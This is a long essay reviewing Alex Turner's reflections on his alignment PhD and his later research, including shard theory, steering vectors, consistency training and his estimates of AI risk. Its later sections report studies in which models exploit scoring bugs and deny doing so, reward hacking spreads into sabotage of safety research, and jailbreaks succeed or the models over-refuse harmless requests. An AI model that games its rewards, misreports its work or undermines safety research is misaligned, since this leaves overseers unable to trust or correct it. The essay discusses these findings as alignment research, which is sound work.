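The reader who thought Turner was describing ordinary stages of a PhD made the best case against this part of the post. The reader argued that alignment is different from rationality, and that after years of work the field should have some established knowledge. The people Turner admired probably had a lot of it, so trying to catch up with them was a good way to learn it. The reader added that wanting to impress the teacher "really does work pretty well" for beginners.

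The reader similarly defended writing carefully. New researchers need credibility, and they earn it by making arguments they can back up. Later they can use it to support a risky idea. On this view, the episode with Pope was a success, because Turner had built a reputation and needed only a few days to see where to use it. The reader worried that others would take the word "mistakes" literally and do the opposite from the start.

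A calculation shows why a confused novice should usually blame himself and defer to the source, while an expert who feels the same confusion should usually blame the source. Suppose a source has 200 passages and 20 of them are wrong. A novice is confused by 90 percent of the wrong passages (18) and half of the right ones (90), so the source is at fault in 18 of the 108 passages that confuse him, or 17 percent. An expert is confused by the same 18 wrong passages but by only 5 percent of the right ones (9), so the source is at fault in 18 of 27, or 67 percent.

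Turner's change fits this pattern. He began to defer less and worry less about criticism as he was finishing his degree, when he had more experience and better prospects than ever. He gives some of the credit to an online story, *Mad Investor Chaos*, whose hero stops to ask why whenever he has the same thought two or three times. He also mentions a renewed gut sense that AI could kill everyone. Because all of this happened at about the same time, we can't tell from his account how much of the change would have happened anyway.

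But 17 percent is a good reason to check. If each check takes eight minutes, as the one on Pavlov did, and always settles the question, the novice finds an error for every 48 minutes of checking and the expert finds one every 12. The novice's other checks are useful too, because they show him what he had misunderstood. Turner describes his old self as never getting that far, because he never let himself think that the source might be wrong, and that was a mistake even for a beginner.

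The answer also depends on how reliable the sources are. If they are wrong in 30 percent of passages, the novice should blame them 44 percent of the time. The reader assumed that alignment had a body of sound results to learn, while Turner believed that status is only weakly related to being right, even within one's own group. Beginners should defer more in a settled science than in a field whose leading figures may be badly wrong, and by 2022 Turner thought alignment was the second kind of field.

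### Seeing one's life as a story

Finally, Turner says he had viewed his life as a story. In 2018 he saw himself as the "upstart alignment researcher", earnest and learning fast. When his wrist injury stopped him from typing, the story no longer fit, and he felt that nothing would go as it should. He compares this with people who say "I'm just not a math person". They may know little mathematics and dislike it, but by saying this they turn those facts into a character they have to play. He advises keeping such stories in books, or at least making sure "you're using them, and they aren't using you".

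The Dublin Review of Books' *just live* defines narrativity as a psychological trait of people who naturally experience their lives as a story or a collection of stories, which is close to what Turner describes. This definition allows for people who lack the trait, but one of Turner's readers doubted that there were any. The reader suggested that people rely on narratives, so the best they can do is choose accurate ones. The reader imagined Turner writing another post in five years about discovering that his decision to live without stories had only hidden them from him. Turner said that he had thought much the same several times but wasn't very worried. He also doubted that genes could build narratives into the mind.

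Another reader replied that the mind could reliably develop something that genes don't specify. The 1984 computer game *Elite* contained 2,048 star systems, too many for its designers to store, so the program generated them from a few starting numbers. Nobody wrote the individual stars into the code, but every player could find the same ones. Similarly, a brain that builds models of everything it encounters would probably build one of itself. This reader counted such self-models as narratives and said that they tend to explain away small contradictions. Someone who decides that he has no narratives may just stop noticing the ones he has.

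A third participant objected that this used the word too broadly. A person can know that rocks fall, feel hungry, and plan to drop a rock on a nut without telling any story about himself. The objector argued that people revise a model when the evidence changes but defend a narrative against evidence, and that they can learn to rely on narratives less. The two ended by agreeing that they disagreed about what is possible for a human mind, although the defender of narratives accepted that learning to notice and question them is valuable.

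The objector made more progress with the reader who had made the prediction about Turner. That reader's concern was mostly social. Employers, schools and friends act on what you tell them about yourself, and they may see you as untrustworthy if you ignore the part they expect you to play. The objector suggested telling people what not to rely on you for, and looking for the worthwhile motives behind a story and planning around those directly. By the end both thought it was a mistake to put the story first, though the reader still thought Turner would have to monitor the stories he told about himself.

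## Rationalized research choices and what became of the research

Daniel Filan and Turner were sitting in the grass at Berkeley in the summer of 2019 when Filan suggested that Turner put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem, showing how its parts fit together. Turner immediately felt uncomfortable. He wouldn't have known where in the diagram to put embedded agency, for example, which covers the problems that arise because an AI system is part of the world it reasons about. It seemed more sensible to him to read more papers and let his views improve along the way.

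In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner calls his reason for waiting, that he needed to read papers first, "a rationalization, plain and simple". Reading papers is useful, but he mentions no particular paper he needed to read, and the same reason would have sounded just as good a year later. A rough diagram might have taken an afternoon. Instead, he kept proving theorems, which had clear boundaries and felt good to finish, and his dissertation contains 281 of them.

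Turner overstates the case when he adds that, unless alignment has already been solved, anyone totally comfortable with Filan's exercise is deluded. By that standard, both discomfort and comfort are reasons to do the exercise, and comfort is the stronger reason. A more useful test would be whether drawing the picture changes what you plan to work on next.

### Doubts he admitted late

In early 2022, Quintin Pope's ideas gave Turner a new reason to think that alignment was solvable. He then noticed that he had become more pessimistic about older approaches, including AUP and several plans for using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. This puzzled him, because he hadn't found any specific objection to them. He suspects that he had never had much hope for them and had avoided admitting it by telling himself that they could work. Once he had something else to hope for, it was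 emotionally safe to admit his doubts.

But he may simply have learned more. Suppose a plan has three steps, and he gives each a 50 percent chance of working if the earlier ones do. The plan then has a 12.5 percent chance of working. He later realizes it also needs a fourth step, which nobody knows how to do, and he gives that step a 10 percent chance. The plan's chance falls to 1.25 percent, although he has found nothing wrong with the first three steps.

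Turner later said something similar in a comment on his post. As he understood the problem better, he had implicitly realized that much of the usual reasoning about alignment was unsuitable, but he still thought he had also been deluding himself. The best evidence for self-deception is the conversation with Filan, because Turner avoided an exercise that might have shown him the missing step three years earlier. Both explanations are probably partly right.

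### Asking for examples and getting unstuck

Turner demands concrete examples from himself and his friends. He once wrote to friends about how circuits in a mind might bargain with each other, then tried to say how a value such as "don't steal" would do this. He couldn't, and told them he didn't really know what he was talking about. He also expects a researcher who proposes to "faithfully reproduce human judgments" to say what concrete benefit this would bring and how.

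When he is stuck on a problem, he goes through a list of tactics and notes which ones work. A reader asked for the list, and he typed out more than twenty, though he admitted that he rarely tries so many. They include:

- Argue that the problem can't be solved, then look for the weakest step in the argument.
- Guess what you will eventually decide to do, and do it now if it seems good.
- Replace a general question with a few specific cases. Instead of asking why agents seek power, draw some small decision problems on a whiteboard and work out what a smart agent would do in each.
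- Ask how surprised you would be to learn that you had asked the wrong question.
- Ask why you are working on this question at all, and whether an easier one would bring the same benefits.

Most of these tactics help with a problem you have already chosen. The whiteboard tactic suits the power-seeking theorems well and could have kept Turner productive on them for years. Only the last two tactics would have made him question whether to work on the theorems.

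Turner also tries to learn from small mistakes. When he nicks his hand with a knife or misses a deadline, he asks what more general error he is making. This could help with research too. Putting off Filan's diagram was a small mistake, but it came from a more general one, preferring work with clear boundaries, which affected several years of his PhD.

### Whether he should have stopped sooner

By 2022 Turner thought he should have left both of his main research topics much earlier. AUP had worked better than might have been expected. In a 2020 paper, he and his colleagues tested it in a large, chaotic game. The system earned points for destroying red dots and had to leave fragile green patterns alone, although its reward did not depend on them. Preserving its ability to pursue a single random goal was enough to make it cautious.

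He nevertheless called AUP pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence, and gave a reader three quick reasons. First, AUP is a reward function, and nobody knows how to use a reward function to produce a system that reliably cares about not breaking vases. If researchers knew how, they could probably build something much more useful than a cautious robot. Second, he thought the earliest very capable systems would need to do something really important, which a penalty on large effects would discourage. Third, a system restricted this way would probably perform much worse than its competitors.

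Another researcher, who had praised AUP in earlier papers, replied that it can be useful without solving the whole problem, because adding the penalty would make some real systems safer. That is a fair objection to calling AUP "pointless", but it doesn't show that AUP deserved four years of Turner's time.

He had heard a version of the objection early on. In 2018 he proposed whitelisting, a forerunner of AUP, as a contribution to safety in the short to medium term, but said he doubted it would work for much more capable systems. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, warned that methods that stop today's robots from breaking vases but fail for very intelligent systems could make the problem worse.

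A researcher who had also given up on impact measures defended the power-seeking theorems and asked why Turner regretted them too. Turner asked the researcher to imagine people saying one day that alignment might not have been solved without Turner's work on power-seeking. This sounded unrealistic to him. He admitted that the test is unreliable, because it can make almost any research look small.

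The researcher thought the imagined future was plausible because others might build on the definitions to design systems that don't seek power. The paper was already useful for persuading people. The researcher had often shown it to machine-learning experts at DeepMind, who took a formal conference paper more seriously than the older, informal arguments.

In October 2024 Turner wrote that he sometimes fantasizes about retracting the paper, so that it stops giving people the idea that optimal policies are a practical guide to what trained systems will do. He was still proud of the mathematics and wasn't disputing the proofs. A follow-up paper had extended the results beyond optimal policies to a wide class of decision-making methods. But if the original paper persuaded experts because they thought it described real training, its success as a reference did some harm.

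Turner was gentler about AUP. He wrote that it hadn't yet mattered for general AI, and that the old worry about a robot breaking vases because it takes an instruction too literally now seemed quaint. A robot built on a language model would know that you didn't want the vase broken, although it might still knock the vase over. He thought AUP might one day help such systems check with their users before doing something drastic, but added that just asking them to check might be enough.

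### Reward and the system's goal

Turner's main complaint about the power-seeking paper is that it treats reward as the system's goal. He had argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). One of the simplest training methods shows what he means. After the system takes action *a* in situation *s* and receives reward *R*, the method adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ:

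$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here π is the probability that the network takes the action, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The reward, multiplied by a step size α, sets how far the network moves in that direction. Reward thus makes the system more likely to repeat what it just did, and the formula doesn't require the system to want reward or even know about it.

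Suppose a cleaning robot gets 1 point for cleaning a room and would get 100 for taking over the computer that keeps its score. The optimal policy is to take over the computer. But if the robot never tries this during training, it never receives the 100 points, so training never strengthens the behaviour, and the robot may just come to tend to clean rooms. Theorems about optimal policies therefore may not describe the robot that training produces.

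Turner makes a related objection to dividing alignment into an outer problem of specifying a good training objective and an inner problem of getting the system to adopt it. In another essay from 2022, he compared a reward function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. On this view, designers need to know which rewards, given when, will produce a system with acceptable values, but they don't need to write down everything they value. He said that "get the AI to care about a robust outer objective" had once seemed clear to him but had come to seem long and confused.

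Defenders of the older approach can reply that a flawed reward function is dangerous even if the system doesn't care about reward. If the robot tries the scoring computer just once, the formula adjusts it 100 times as much as it does for cleaning a room. Paul Christiano has also said that he never expected a disaster to come from AI systems misunderstanding what people want. He was worried about systems whose proposals are too complicated for people to judge, and about systems that behave well only until they can get away with behaving badly. Turner's example of the sensible robot and the vase doesn't address either worry.

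Experiments in 2025 on reward hacking gave each side some support. Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR reported that leading models had exploited bugs in its scoring code but disavowed such cheating when asked about it. So the models understood what the user wanted and cheated anyway. This counts against the hope that understanding would be enough, and it shows that errors in the scoring still matter.

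Other results fit Turner's account better. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The scoring was the same in both cases, so the researchers couldn't have predicted the other misbehaviour from the reward function alone.

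Turner worked on a similar experiment with Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They encouraged a model to cheat, threw out every answer in which it did, and trained it on the honest answers with the encouragement removed from the prompts. The model cheated more often afterwards. This resembles Turner's worry about his own studies, that praise for a good action can strengthen a bad reason for it. However, a result about a language model is only weak evidence about people.

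Together, these results support dropping the assumption that a system will pursue whatever earned it reward. They also give designers good reason to keep checking what they reward for mistakes, which was the practical point of the outer problem.

### From shard theory to experiments

Turner and Pope developed shard theory in 2022 as an alternative to describing a mind as pursuing a single fixed goal. A shard is a part of a mind's decision-making that is active in particular situations. To predict how someone will act on seeing his mother again, you would ask how their last meeting went, whether he is shy and whether he is tired, rather than work out how he could best achieve his life's purpose. The theory also predicts that people care more about a friend when they can see him, because they mostly learned to care about him when he was there. If AI systems work similarly, their values may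 not have to be perfect, since each shard that cares about people will have some influence on what the system does.

In October 2024 Turner still thought shard theory was broadly right, but he wished he had stated it as a set of separate claims that others could criticize. He also thought "shard frame" would have been a better name. He and Pope had underestimated how much work it would take to explain the basic ideas, and never got far into the more interesting ones. It was harder to say what a chatbot's shards would be than a person's.

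Turner switched to experiments at the end of 2022 because AI was advancing quickly and he was tired of arguing on LessWrong. Andrew Critch, another researcher, had told him that arguing wouldn't convince people. Critch said that if Turner wanted them to accept his theory, he should use it to do something they couldn't, and wait for them to ask how.

His team began with a small network that moved a mouse through a maze towards some cheese. They recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a decision, with and without the cheese. When they subtracted the difference while the network was running, the mouse ignored the cheese and headed for the right-hand side of the maze, as it had often done in training. Turner's team then tried the method on the language model GPT-2-XL. To make its text more positive, for example, they could compare its activations *h* on the words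 "Love" and "Hate" and add the difference, multiplied by a chosen strength *c*:

$$h' = h + c\,(h_{\text{Love}} - h_{\text{Hate}})$$

Researchers call such a difference a steering vector, and it changes what a model does without further training. In January 2023, when he had seen the method work on only a few mazes, Turner wrote that he was 60 percent confident it would be a big deal for language models. Dozens of papers followed, and in 2024 Anthropic used a related technique to make its model Claude constantly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. But at Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja failed to raise Gemini's benchmark scores with steering.

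Turner was right to be proud of the forecast, and unlike his account of his earlier doubts, it doesn't depend on his memory. But it is one forecast, and he decided for himself what counted as a big deal. A success favours someone who said 60 percent over someone who said 50 percent by only 1.2 to 1, and over a skeptic who said 10 percent by 6 to 1. The success is also weak evidence for shard theory. The mouse seemed to have two separate tendencies, as the theory predicts, but someone who had never heard of shards could have found and used the same vectors.

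His later work at DeepMind depended even less on the theory. In 2025 he and four colleagues studied consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore parts of a prompt that shouldn't affect its answer. For example, the model should answer "What is 2+2?" the same way when the prompt begins with a claim that a math expert usually picks 5. The older version of the method records the model's answer to the plain question, then trains it to give that answer when the claim is added. The team's new version instead trains the model's activations on the question with the claim to match those on the plain question.

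In Turner's (2025) summary of the results, the older version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 67.8 to 2.9 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it made the model refuse more harmless requests, increasing these refusals about as much as ordinary training on examples did. The new version stopped fewer jailbreaks but hardly increased these refusals. The two versions reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, about equally well.

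Neither version requires anyone to write the right answers, because the model's answer to the plain question is the target. This is an advantage, since a fixed set of examples goes out of date. It also means the method can't correct a model whose answer to the plain question is already bad.

### From optimism to one in three

At the end of his PhD, Turner wrote that he felt "relatively optimistic" about alignment. By October 2026 he was much gloomier in public. At a summit held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). He called for the leading companies to slow their largest training runs while smaller developers carried on. The Hindi news site Jagran (2026) gives the same figure and reports that he was also concerned about competition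 between companies and the use of AI to monitor AI.

He gave no overall estimate of the risk in 2022, so it is hard to say how far he had changed his mind. Someone can believe that alignment is solvable and still expect companies to move too fast to solve it. "It depends on what we do next," he told the summit. His 2024 remark that AI had turned out "friendlier and softer" than he expected came before most of the evidence on reward hacking.

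The one-in-three figure is imprecise. He reportedly called it an intuitive judgment, and in September he had given roughly the same odds for an AI takeover with no time limit. If both numbers were exact, he would have to believe that nearly any AI takeover would happen within ten years and kill everyone. His estimate is still a much stronger claim than the "non-zero chance" of extinction in the next decade that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

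### What he wants from alignment researchers

Turner has complained that alignment researchers rarely bet or give numbers for the risk from AI, and that much of their theory makes no testable predictions until AI has begun to improve very rapidly. He thinks words such as "deconfusion" help protect this theory from being proved wrong, though he had used the word himself in 2022 for his work on power-seeking. His own ten-year estimate of the risk has a number and a deadline, but someone who bet that AI will kill everyone could not collect if they won. His forecast about steering vectors is a better example to follow, because other people could see within a year or two whether the method had caught on.

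Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gives partly similar advice in *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), a guide to studying how AI systems work internally. He recommends spending at most about a month on the basics before starting small projects of a few days each, which would have ruled out Turner's plan to read more papers first. But Nanda tells beginners not to worry much at first about choosing important problems, because that judgment takes a long time to develop, and to rely on a mentor for it if they can. Turner wishes he had tried to see the whole problem from the start. Nanda's order is easier for a beginner to follow, but it works only if the beginner listens when someone more experienced questions their choice of problem. Turner didn't take up Filan's suggestion in 2019.
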